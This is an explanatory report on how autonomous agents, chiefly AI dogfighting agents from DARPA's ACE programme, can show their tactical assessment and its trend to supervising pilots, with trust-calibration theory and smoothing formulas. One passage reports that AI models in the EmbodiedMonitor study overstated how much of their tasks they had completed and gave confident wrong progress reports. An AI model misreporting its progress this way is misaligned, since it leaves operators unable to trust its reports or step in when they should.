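# Displaying an autonomous agent's tactical assessment and its trend to human operators

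## What does an autonomous agent's tactical assessment tell a human operator?

Many autonomous aircraft, ships and robots have a human supervisor who can step in. Such a machine can continually assess how its task is going and report its assessment to the supervisor as a symbol, a number or speech. These displays are meant to help the supervisor decide when to leave the machine alone and when to take over. Research on them is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and draws on aviation, naval command and robotics.

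Air combat is a clear example. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, reported in July that AI agents were flying modified F-16 fighters in Florida while a pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor them. A switch transfers control between the pilot and the AI. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Suppose one is turning hard against an opponent while the pilot on board is busy with another task, such as planning the next leg of the mission, but may take the controls at any moment. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, designed a prototype cockpit display for this arrangement.

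The pilot in this scene is the *operator*, the person who supervises an autonomous agent and can take over from it or redirect it. The AI's *tactical assessment* is its current judgement of how well or badly placed it is in the fight. In a dogfight the assessment can take three values: offensive if the AI's aircraft is in a position to attack, defensive if the opponent's is, and neutral if neither has the advantage. The *trend* is how fast and in which direction the assessment has been changing over a stated recent period, such as the last ten seconds. A pilot who sees only "neutral" can't tell whether the AI's position has been getting better or worse. It has worsened if the assessment was offensive ten seconds ago, and improved if it was defensive.

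### Four kinds of report

An assessment describes the situation. A display can also show how sure the agent is of its assessment, how likely it is to succeed, and how reliable it has been in the past. Operators can easily confuse these. The table gives invented values for a single moment in a dogfight.

| Kind of report | Question | Value | How to check it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | How well placed is the agent now? | Offensive | Compare it with the recorded positions and speeds of both aircraft |
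| Certainty | How likely is that judgement to be right? | 60% | See whether about 60% of such judgements were right |
| Likelihood of success | Will the agent win within a stated time? | 35% in the next 30 seconds | See whether about 35% of such moments led to a win in time |
| Past reliability | How often has it won from similar positions? | 9 fights in 10 | Count the fights, after deciding which ones were similar |

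These values are consistent with each other. The AI is behind its opponent, but its certainty is low because its sensors keep losing the other aircraft. A win in the next half minute is unlikely because the opponent is still out of range. The AI's record is still excellent because it usually wins such fights after a minute or two. A pilot who took "offensive" to mean "about to win" would look away too soon. A pilot who took 35% as the chance of winning the whole fight might interrupt an agent that nearly always wins from there.

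Real agents show the same divergence. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models through 100 simulated household tasks, such as finding a mop and cleaning a stain. At each step, the model reported which task requirements were currently met, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It also gave a probability that each report was right. The researchers checked the reports against the simulator's records. In about half of the runs, the simulator also interfered, for instance by making the robot drop what it held. As the runs went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their judgements of the current state became less accurate. Late in a run, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

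Setbacks gave the models particular trouble. One model picked up a mop, the simulator made the mop fall, and the model reported "no change" with 99% confidence. Yang and colleagues also scored how well stated confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. Every model scored lower on its latest change (53 to 83%) than on its current state (63 to 93%). An agent's confidence about its current state is therefore a poor guide to its confidence about the direction of change, and a display that shows a trend may need a separate confidence for it. The figures do not transfer to a fighter, because these were general-purpose models reading camera images of a kitchen, and they judged change over a single action, which is much shorter than a trend.

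*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes five separate indicators that an agent can compute about itself: whether it has understood the user's intent, whether its model of the world fits what it observes, whether its planning method is good enough for the task, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and what its past experience suggests. The running example is a delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before a pursuer catches it. When the vehicle first attempts a task it understands perfectly, the intent indicator should be high and the experience indicator low. A compulsory detour should lower the outcome indicator even though the vehicle's software has not changed. These expectations come from reasoning about how the indicators ought to behave, and the paper gives full methods for computing only the outcome and planning indicators.

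The word "confidence" can mean either the certainty of a judgement or the likelihood of success. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, showed people sentences such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The robot had simulated its task 100 times and compared the good results with the bad ones, so "confidence" here meant the likelihood of success. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) uses "task confidence" in the same sense, for an estimate that the agent revises during a mission when events differ from its predictions. Neither measure gives the probability that an assessment such as "defensive" is correct.

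### Trust, reliance and attention

Whichever of these reports a display shows, it affects the operator through their trust in the agent. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much of the field still uses, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Trustworthiness* is how well the agent actually performs in a given situation, and *calibrated trust* is trust that matches the agent's trustworthiness in that situation.

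Lee and See add two finer distinctions that matter for a changing display. Trust has good *resolution* if large differences in the agent's capability produce similarly large differences in trust. Its *temporal specificity* is high if it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, and low if it follows only long-term changes. A pilot may know exactly how often an AI wins on average and still not know that it is about to lose this fight. Showing the pilot an assessment with its trend remedies this, provided that the assessment changes with the AI's actual chances.

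Trust is an attitude, while reliance is an act. *Appropriate reliance* means leaving the task to the agent when it would do better than the operator and taking over when it would do worse. The literature calls the two ways this can fail misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers.

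How much operators trust an agent often doesn't match how they act. An operator may trust an agent, for example, but lack the time to engage it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance raised people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. They conclude that designers should aim at observable behaviour rather than trust, which can't be observed. The robot study by Conlon and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Robots failed significantly less often when people had seen an accurate forecast, but trust ratings rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. A display can therefore be useful without making anyone trust the agent more, and a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the benefit.

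Two further terms describe the burden a display places on the operator and the benefit it provides. *Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* warns that constantly monitoring indicators of this kind can raise workload. For the pilot in the dogfight, who has another job to do, the added workload may determine whether the indicator is worth having. *Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. In 1995, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen next. In the dogfight, a pilot perceives that the opponent is behind the right wing, understands that this puts the AI on the defensive, and foresees a shot within seconds.

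Experimenters usually measure these things in the following ways:

- For workload, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate six aspects of a task, among them mental demand, time pressure and frustration.
- For trust, questionnaires ask people to rate qualities of the agent such as its reliability and capability.
- For situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) freezes a simulation, hides the displays and asks people what is happening and what will happen next.

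### The transparency model

Endsley's levels describe what is in the operator's head. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned them into a model of what an agent's interface should show. In the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, *transparency* is how far an interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model sorts the information into three levels:

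- Level 1 shows the agent's current state, goals, actions and plans.
- Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints that it took into account.
- Level 3 shows what it expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

Endsley's levels build on one another, since nobody can predict the course of a fight without first understanding it. The SAT levels need not build on one another, and Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) restates the levels as independent and adds feedback between them. When a projected outcome does not occur, the agent changes its plan, and the new plan changes its reasoning and projections.

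A tactical assessment fits mainly at level 1, because it reports the agent's present state. A win estimate belongs at level 3. The reason for a "defensive" reading, such as the opponent's greater speed and tighter turn, would be level 2 information, which a three-way indicator alone doesn't show. Past reliability fits in more than one place, since Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both reasoning and outcomes.

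The trend is harder to assign to a level. It records how a level 1 quantity has changed, so it contains no projection by the agent. But operators will use it to look ahead, assuming that a fight that has been getting worse will keep getting worse. That forecast is the operator's own, and it can be wrong in ways the agent could have foreseen. For example, an AI that gives up position for a few seconds to gain speed will show a falling trend even when its plan is sound. Only a level 2 or level 3 display would show that the dip was intentional.

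Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust in general, because a good interface should make the operator trust an unreliable agent less. They expect workload to grow as a display gives the operator more to read, though an agent that calculates its own chances of success saves the operator some of that work.

### When trust is too high or too low

To say when trust has gone wrong, one has to compare the agent with the person who would replace it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, do this with four probabilities:

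- P_auto is the probability that the agent will succeed at the task.
- P_trust is the operator's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the probability that the operator will succeed by hand.
- P_self is the operator's estimate of P_man. (The paper writes it as P_man with a hat.)

The simplest definition of over-trust would be P_trust > P_auto, an estimate of the agent that is too generous. Because P_trust is hard to measure, Okamura and Yamada use definitions that they can tie to the operator's choice between agent and manual control:

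- Over-trust: P_trust > P_self and P_man > P_auto. The operator rates the agent above their own ability, although the agent is in fact worse than they are.
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_self and P_man < P_auto. The operator rates the agent below their own ability, although the agent is in fact better.

Suppose a pilot would win a given fight with probability 0.7 and knows it, so P_man and P_self are both 0.7. The AI would win with probability 0.5, but the pilot believes its probability is 0.8. The pilot therefore leaves the AI in control, thinking it is more likely to win. This is a mistake because the pilot is actually more likely to win, so both conditions for over-trust hold. Over 100 such fights, the AI would win about 20 fewer than the pilot would have.

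Now suppose the pilot puts the AI's chance at 0.6. That is still too high, but it is below the pilot's own 0.7, so the pilot correctly takes over. Trust is poorly calibrated here, but reliance is appropriate. Oddly, the definitions can also count a pilot who is right about the AI as over-trusting it. If the pilot correctly puts the AI's chance at 0.5 but puts their own at 0.4, when it is really 0.7, both conditions for over-trust hold again. A better display of the AI's assessment could not correct this error, because the pilot has misjudged their own chance.

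By the same comparison, a bad assessment is a reason to take over only if the operator would have a better chance of success than the agent. Okamura and Yamada tested their definitions with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. Bad weather cut the drone's success rate from 90% to 50%, and they designed the images so that people working by hand would average more than 75%, so a warning about the drone's performance was a good reason to take over. In a dogfight, a bad position lowers the chance of winning no matter who is flying. If the AI's chance of winning has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, and the pilot's chance from the same position would be 0.3, the pilot should leave the AI in control even though the indicator has gone from offensive to defensive.

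## How was the assessment shown to pilots watching an AI fly a dogfight?

The *O/N/D indicator*, which shows whether an AI judges itself offensive, neutral or defensive, comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA began in 2019. ACE's contractors built AI agents that could dogfight, but DARPA chose the dogfight mainly as a hard test of trust. According to the programme's summary page, DARPA's *ACE*, the work would produce methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in such agents. Under this plan the pilot becomes a mission commander and chooses targets and strategy while the AI handles the manoeuvring, but this works only if the pilot can stop watching the AI.

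ACE moved from simulators to real aircraft in about three years. In August 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none in a simulator, according to *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), a set of slides by ACE's former manager Dan Javorsek. In December 2022 agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, against simulated opponents (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first test of its kind. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to disengage the AI (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*,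 2024).

Officials withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Without it, outsiders can't say how much trust the AI deserved in a fight. They can't judge this from the safety pilots' record either, because the pilots were there to prevent accidents, and an AI can fly safely and still lose.

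The test aircraft have since taken on harder tasks. In December 2025 the Air Force was preparing the X-62A for a new radar and other equipment (Defense News, *Radar, other upgrades planned for experimental US Air Force AI fighter*, 2025). In April 2026 AI agents on the same aircraft used an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The modified F-16s that began flying in Florida this year also came out of ACE. DARPA will use them in a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, to test teams of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the successor programme at the time, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

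DARPA's July announcement doesn't mention a display of the AI's tactical assessment. Such a display could matter more at long range than in a dogfight. A pilot in a dogfight can check an assessment such as "offensive" by looking out of the cockpit, but a pilot whose opponent is 40 miles away can check it only against sensor data.

### The simulated cockpit

DARPA gave part of ACE's work on trust to SoarTech, an American software company. SoarTech's award notice described a plan to estimate the pilot's trust from behaviour and bodily signals, compare it with the AI's abilities, and adjust that trust to match. The company led the first phase with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021). In June 2022 Glenn Taylor of SoarTech presented the resulting prototype, TrustMATE, at a defence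 industry conference.

The design in Taylor's slides is a loop:

1. The system estimates the pilot's trust. It uses heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance and eye movements, and it notes whether the pilot takes over or attends to other tasks.
2. An *outside assessor*, a program separate from the AI that is flying, rates the AI from its record in similar situations.
3. The system compares the two and changes the display to raise or lower the pilot's trust.

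Taylor identifies misplaced trust using Okamura and Yamada's definitions of over-trust and under-trust, which require P_man, the chance that this pilot would win from the current position. Taylor's loop measures the pilot's trust and rates the AI, but it doesn't estimate P_man. The display can therefore inform the pilot about the AI, but the pilot still has to judge which of them would do better.

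The second task recreates the job that ACE intends for the pilot and lets experimenters measure trust. In the method Javorsek describes, experimenters divide the pilot's attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, and track the pilot's eyes. A pilot who trusts the AI should spend more time on the commander's task.

Taylor says only that the pilot is "busy with other tasks", but a related project shows what such tasks can involve. In *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell describe a pilot in an L-29, a small two-seat training jet, who directed up to four drones against attacking cruise missiles while an AI agent controlled the jet. The pilot had to follow a separate battle, talk to controllers by radio and decide which drone should attack which target, and any glance at the AI's status took time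 from this work.

SoarTech built its cockpit in virtual reality, using the Unity game engine and a headset that tracks the wearer's eyes. The headset imitated a fighter pilot's helmet-mounted display, which projects information in front of the eyes so that the pilot can still see it while looking around the sky or down at another screen. But every added symbol covers part of the view, and Taylor notes that there was little room to add any.

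The display already showed heading, speed and altitude. Symbols marked aircraft outside the field of view, with a filled triangle for hostile, an empty triangle for unknown and a filled half circle for friendly. A frame marked the target and showed its distance, the angle at which it was flying relative to the pilot's aircraft, and its closing speed. A ring was orange when the AI had control and green when the pilot did. SoarTech had to fit its trust cues around these elements, which helps explain why two of the cues consist of a few characters.

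### The three cues

SoarTech based the cues on interviews with pilots, earlier research on trust, and existing cockpit displays. Taylor summarises the interviews under three headings (safety, performance and situation assessment) and adds "trends". The prototype has one cue for each heading.

**The O/N/D indicator** shows the AI's assessment of the situation, using the letters O, N and D with a pointer beside them. Taylor labels it "with trend", but the slides don't specify how the pilot reads the trend from the symbol or what period it covers. One of Taylor's sources for the design was a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, who showed people a system's current confidence together with its recent history.

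The indicator shows the AI's own assessment of the fight, so it can reveal the AI's mistakes in a way that an outside rating cannot. If the pilot can see an opponent close behind and the indicator reads O, the AI has misread the fight and is probably choosing its manoeuvres on that basis. But the pilot has to look outside to notice the mistake, and a pilot absorbed in the second task sees only a reassuring O.

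Taylor doesn't explain how the AI reaches its judgement. Dideriksen and colleagues give one possible calculation, which they used to score pilots for instructors and commanders. It rates the risk an aircraft imposes on an opponent by how squarely the aircraft sits behind the opponent and how directly it is flying towards the opponent. Each measure is 1 inside a 45-degree cone, 0 outside a 90-degree cone, and scaled in between. The average of the two, adjusted for distance, is the risk imposed. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the risk received.

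Suppose the AI's aircraft scores 1 for being directly behind its opponent and 0.5, on an even scale, for a heading midway between the two cones. The risk imposed is then 0.75 before the adjustment for distance. The risk received is 0 because the opponent is in front and flying away. A designer could subtract the risk received from the risk imposed and label a large positive result offensive, a large negative result defensive and anything between neutral. This calculation leaves out speed and altitude, although an aircraft with more of both can often escape from a bad position. Two AIs that use different formulas could therefore show different letters in the same fight.

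**The win estimate** covers performance. The text "W30: 75" means the AI has a 75% chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. The outside assessor calculates this number from the AI's record. In the simplest version, it might find 200 similar past moments and count 150 in which the AI won within 30 seconds. The other 50 would include both defeats and fights that were still undecided after 30 seconds.

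The reliability of such an estimate depends on the record behind it, and ACE's flights show how quickly a record can go out of date. According to Kohler, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and Breaking Defense reports that some revisions took less than a day. After each change, an assessor would have to decide whether earlier fights still counted as evidence about the new version. Simulated fights could supply more cases, but DARPA found some differences between simulation and live flight when the first agents flew the X-62A.

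The win estimate and the O/N/D indicator can also conflict, since different programs produce them. An O beside "W30: 10" may mean that the AI has a good position but is too far away to shoot, or that it has wrongly assessed its position as good. The display is the same in both cases, and Taylor doesn't report how pilots interpreted this combination.

**The manoeuvre indicator** is for safety. A tight turn presses a fighter pilot into the seat with several times the force of gravity, or several *g*. High *g* drains blood from the head and can cause a blackout, so pilots tense their muscles before a hard turn. They know when the turn is coming if they are flying, but may not if they are planning a drone attack while an AI flies.

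SoarTech's indicator moved around the helmet display to show the direction and strength of a manoeuvre some seconds before it happened. Tones accompanied the symbol, and a voice warned the pilot when the predicted g exceeded a threshold. Of the three cues, only SoarTech's showed what the AI was about to do. It was useful even to a pilot who trusted the AI completely, because the pilot still needed time to brace. The sound also suited the second task, because a pilot can hear a warning while reading something else.

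### What pilots thought of them

Pilots found the O/N/D indicator useful. Some asked to see it only when the AI was defensive, which Taylor connects with Okamura and Yamada's advice to show a cue only when trust needs correcting. But the AI can be in a bad position without the pilot's trust being wrong, so the two ideas are less alike than Taylor implies. Showing the indicator only when the AI is defensive would also hide a slide from offensive to neutral, so pilots would lose the early warning that a trend can give.

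The win estimate fared worse. Taylor calls it "challenging to compute" and says it must be reliable to be useful. The suggested remedy is to combine the outside assessor's rating with the AI's self-assessment. This makes sense because an assessor that knows only past fights may miss a sensor fault that the AI can detect in itself, while an AI that has misread the fight will probably misjudge its chances too. But a combined number needs a rule for cases where the two sources conflict, and Taylor doesn't propose one.

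The manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated the prototype. SoarTech expected it to be more useful in real flight, where a pilot feels the turn. This is plausible, but a headset on the ground can't test it, because missing a warning there has no physical effect on the pilot.

These findings are weak evidence because Taylor's slides don't give the number of pilots, their ratings of the cues or any statistics, and don't compare pilots who had the cues with pilots who didn't. Pilots may have liked the O/N/D indicator because it helped them decide when to take over, or because it was easy to understand and made the cockpit feel less opaque. Only the first reason would show that the indicator improved reliance, and the slides have no data on whether pilots took over at better moments.

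A brief search found no fuller paper on the prototype and no controlled test of the O/N/D indicator. In related work on a different problem, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which nine pilots supervised an AI in live flight to find out whether trust could be measured as it changed. SoarTech now advertises TrustMATE as "a complete human-AI trust calibration solution", but the 2022 slides describe a much less finished prototype, with one cue that pilots liked, one that was hard to compute and one that didn't fully work.

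### What the builders learned

Taylor's practical lessons are more informative than the pilots' comments, because they concern problems SoarTech had while building the system and don't depend on a sample of pilots. The first lesson is that the display depends heavily on the AI's supplier. SoarTech needed suppliers to provide ratings of trustworthiness, assessments of the situation and predictions of what the AI would do next, but different AIs did not produce equivalent data.

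Javorsek compares several of the agent designs in ACE. An autopilot that follows written rules is very predictable and easy to explain. An agent that learns the whole task by trial and error in simulation offers "very little explainability", though it may discover new tactics. Hybrids fall in between. A rule-based agent may already contain a rule that separates offensive from defensive positions, so a display can show that rule's result. A learned agent may turn sensor readings directly into control movements, without sorting positions into three classes or planning a turn several seconds ahead. Its supplier would have to build the assessment as an extra component, and the pilot would then need to know whether that component reflects what drives the agent's choices.

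In April 2026 the X-62A team installed an agent from a third-party supplier, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. If one display is used for agents from different suppliers, a D should mean the same thing for each. That requires a common definition of "defensive" and a common period for the trend, and Taylor's slides provide neither.

Taylor points out that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the AI less. The company that built the AI then has a conflict of interest, because it must provide the data that counts against its own product. An outside assessor reduces this conflict for the win estimate, but the O/N/D indicator and the manoeuvre warning both depend on the AI's own output.

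SoarTech's other main lesson was that the display must slow changes in the assessment to a rate that people can perceive. The AIs often produced several assessments within a second. An AI near the boundary between neutral and defensive might switch back and forth faster than a pilot could read the letter, even if the fight had barely changed. Taylor warns that a poor interface can reduce trust in an AI that is performing well, and a flickering indicator could do this by making an AI that is flying steadily look indecisive.

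## How is a changing assessment turned into a stable symbol and a trend?

Suppose an AI assesses a dogfight and sends the display a numerical score ten times a second. To show the pilot a steady letter and a trend mark, software has to smooth the score, sort it into a category and measure how fast it has been changing. These steps can't restore information missing from the score, so designers have to choose the score first.

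### Scoring the position

The simplest score is a formula for how well the AI's aircraft is placed relative to its opponent. McGrew, Roy and How (2010) introduced one in *Air-Combat Strategy Using Approximate Dynamic Programming*, and Kurniawan, Vamplew and colleagues (2020) later used it to train an AI pilot in *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*. The formula uses two angles and a distance. The aspect angle (AA) is 0° if the AI's aircraft is directly behind its opponent and 180° if directly in front. The antenna train angle (ATA) is 0° if the AI's nose points straight at the opponent and 180° if straight away. R is the distance between the two aircraft in metres.

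- Angle part: A = ½ × [(1 − AA/180°) + (1 − ATA/180°)]
- Range part: D = exp(−|R − 380| / 900)
- Score: S = A × D

The 380 is the desired firing distance in metres, and the 900 follows from Kurniawan and colleagues' default setting for how quickly the score falls as the range moves away from that distance. An AI 380 metres behind its opponent and pointing straight at it scores 1. At 800 metres, with AA at 30° and ATA at 20°, the angle part is 0.86, the range part is 0.63 and the score is 0.54.

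This works as a training reward but badly as an O/N/D indicator. An AI directly behind its opponent but 3,000 metres away scores 0.05, and an AI with an opponent on its own tail also scores close to 0. A display that showed D for every low score would therefore show it whenever the aircraft were far apart. *Effectiveness of autonomous decision-making for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles in dogfight engagements* (Ramírez López and Żbikowski, 2018) uses a scale from −1 to +1 instead. In the notation above, the angle part of the score is 1 − (AA + ATA)/180°, which is positive when the AI has the better angles and negative when the opponent does. The score shrinks towards zero as distance increases, so a fight with a distant opponent is rated neutral.

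*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) sorts close-range positions directly into three categories. The agent has the advantage if its ATA is at most 30° and its AA is under 60°, the disadvantage if the opponent meets the same conditions, and neither otherwise. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses an advantage term that rewards a small ATA and a short distance regardless of where the opponent is pointing, so two aircraft flying straight at each other would both score well. The training reward has a separate term for missile threats, but a display that used only the advantage term would show O to both sides.

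No formula of this kind includes the opponent's skill. Ramírez López and Żbikowski simulated several hundred fights in which the opponent picked the best, an average or the worst available manoeuvre. From starts that favoured neither side, the AI's mean score against the average opponent was +0.38. Against the worst opponent, the AI finished clearly ahead from every start, including the defensive one. Skill had a much larger effect than a 20% difference in thrust and turning ability. The same D can therefore precede a likely win or a likely loss, depending on the opponent. The simulation kept each aircraft's energy constant, so its results don't measure the effect of speed and altitude.

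### Estimating how the fight will end

A learned value function looks further ahead. It estimates the total reward that an agent can expect from its current state s, and it counts later rewards for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1. McGrew's thesis, *Real-time maneuvering decisions for autonomous air combat*, computed an approximate value function and used it to choose manoeuvres in real time. Such a function can give a low value to a position that looks good but usually leads to a loss. The thesis also reports that the method learned to exploit an opponent's manoeuvring strategy, so a value learned against one opponent may be too optimistic against another.

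Israelsen and colleagues object that a value function keeps only the average outcome. If a win is worth +1,000 and a loss −1,000, a value of 0 could mean a certain draw or even odds of winning and losing. The scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten makes every value ten times as large without changing the agent's behavior. A threshold on such a score can't be interpreted until someone has compared the values with the results of actual fights.

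Repeated simulation preserves the whole spread of outcomes. It is the basis of outcome assessment, the best-developed part of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), the framework in which Israelsen and colleagues define their five indicators. The calculation has four steps:

1. The agent simulates the rest of the task many times from its current state.
2. It compares each result with the lowest result that its evaluator would accept.
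3. It works out G, the average amount by which runs exceed that standard, and L, the average amount by which they fall short. Runs on the other side of the standard count as zero.
4. It reports (G − L)/(G + L), which lies between −1 and +1.

In a dogfight, the result could be the number of seconds the AI spends in a firing position minus the number its opponent does, with 0 as the standard. If 70 of 100 simulated fights end at +10 and 30 end at −20, then G is 7, L is 6 and the score is 0.08. The AI wins 70% of the runs, but the score is barely positive because its losing margin is twice its winning margin. The score measures expected margins, so a display should not present it as a chance of winning.

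Turning such a score into words also requires choosing the boundaries between them. In the 2022 robot study by Conlon and colleagues, "good" covered scores from 0.25 to 0.75, and "very good" began at 0.75. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and set new boundaries. If the average gain is four times the average loss, an operator would see the same forecast labelled "good" under the 2022 boundaries and "very good" under the 2024 boundaries.

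A poor outcome score also doesn't identify the cause. Israelsen and colleagues describe a simulated delivery in which every run ended badly because the planning program had not finished improving its plan. The outcome score of −1 was a correct forecast, but a very hard route could have produced the same score. The cause matters to a pilot deciding whether to take over, because a person may do better than a bad planner but would still have to deal with a bad position. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) set out a separate score for the planner, called solver quality, which compares it with one that the agent's designers trust.

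### When to run the simulation again

Simulating many fights takes computing time, and a forecast goes out of date as the real fight unfolds. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* proposes that an agent repeat the simulation only when it observes something its model gave a low probability. The agent measures this with a *surprise index*, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. If a robot's model gives a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of one, 7% of two and 3% of three, seeing one gives an index of 0.10 and seeing two gives 0.03. The robot reassesses when the index falls below 0.05, so seeing two craters triggers a new forecast but seeing one does not.

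Conlon and colleagues (2024) first tested the method in simulation. When obstacles moved partway through a delivery, agents that reassessed themselves after surprises completed significantly more deliveries than agents that assessed themselves only at the start. When the obstacles stayed put, the two did equally well. Confidence also fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them. They then tested the method on real robots and demonstrated it with a human supervisor, but a demonstration isn't enough to establish whether supervisors make better decisions.

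The best evidence from human participants concerns forecasts made before a task begins. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 online participants approved or cancelled a robot's delivery runs. Those who saw both the outcome and solver-quality reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the robot slightly more. No participant saw the reports change during a run.

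A trend display can mislead a pilot if it updates the forecast only when something surprises the AI. For example, an AI's model may give it a 40% chance of losing a fight, which then goes badly through a series of ordinary setbacks. Because none of them is surprising, the displayed forecast stays at 40%, and the pilot would read the flat trend as stability. A trend display therefore needs regular updates, even if surprises prompt extra ones.

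### Using a record of similar cases

An outside assessor can count the outcomes of earlier fights instead of running a simulation. Those outcomes already include the effects of opponents' skill, sensor faults and other factors that nobody thought to model. This method is weak when a situation has no precedent. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that judges its ability from experience in similar surroundings. It could drive competently through corridors but not through laboratory rooms, and it applied what it had learned in one corridor to others. When it did not recognise its surroundings, it asked a person. A pilot in a dogfight has no time to answer, but the display could leave the number blank when the record contains too few similar fights.

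### From score to letter

Whatever its source, the score will jump about, and the usual remedy is an *exponential average*. Each time a new score arrives, the software moves the smoothed score part of the way towards it:

new smoothed score = old smoothed score + a × (latest score − old smoothed score)

The fraction a depends on the time between scores, Δt, and on the filter's *time constant*, τ: a = 1 − e^(−Δt/τ). With ten scores a second and a time constant of 1 second, a is about 0.095, so each new score moves the average just under a tenth of the way toward that score.

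Thresholds then convert the smoothed score into a letter. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), D might be below 0.40, O above 0.70 and N between. If the smoothed score hovers around 0.40, the letter will keep switching between D and N. A *margin* prevents this by requiring the score to pass the threshold by a set amount before the letter changes. With a margin of 0.05, the letter changes from N to D only when the smoothed score drops below 0.35, and returns to N only when the score rises above 0.45.

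Now let the AI's score hold steady at 0.65 and then fall by 0.1 a second. After t seconds of falling, the smoothed score is

0.65 − 0.1 × [t − τ(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

With τ at 1 second, the fall unfolds like this:

- At 2.5 seconds, the raw score crosses 0.40.
- At 3.5 seconds, the smoothed score crosses 0.40.
- At 4.0 seconds, the smoothed score crosses 0.35 and the letter changes to D.

The pilot sees the AI's assessment change to D (defensive) about 1.5 seconds after the raw score crosses the threshold. The filter causes about 1 second of this delay and the margin causes the rest. By the time D appears, the raw score has fallen to 0.25.

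A designer can shorten the delay only by accepting a less steady display. The table repeats the example with other time constants and the same margin, on the assumption that the random error in each raw score is unrelated to the error in the previous one.

| Time constant | Random error left after smoothing | Letter changes to D | Raw score at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 44% | 3.3 s | 0.33 |
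| 1 s | 22% | 4.0 s | 0.25 |
| 4 s | 11% | 6.1 s | 0.04 |

Quadrupling the time constant halves the random error, but the longest time constant delays the D until the AI's position can hardly get worse. Smoothing also doesn't remove persistent errors. If the AI has mistaken a friendly aircraft for its opponent, every score is wrong in the same way, so averaging the scores doesn't reduce the error.

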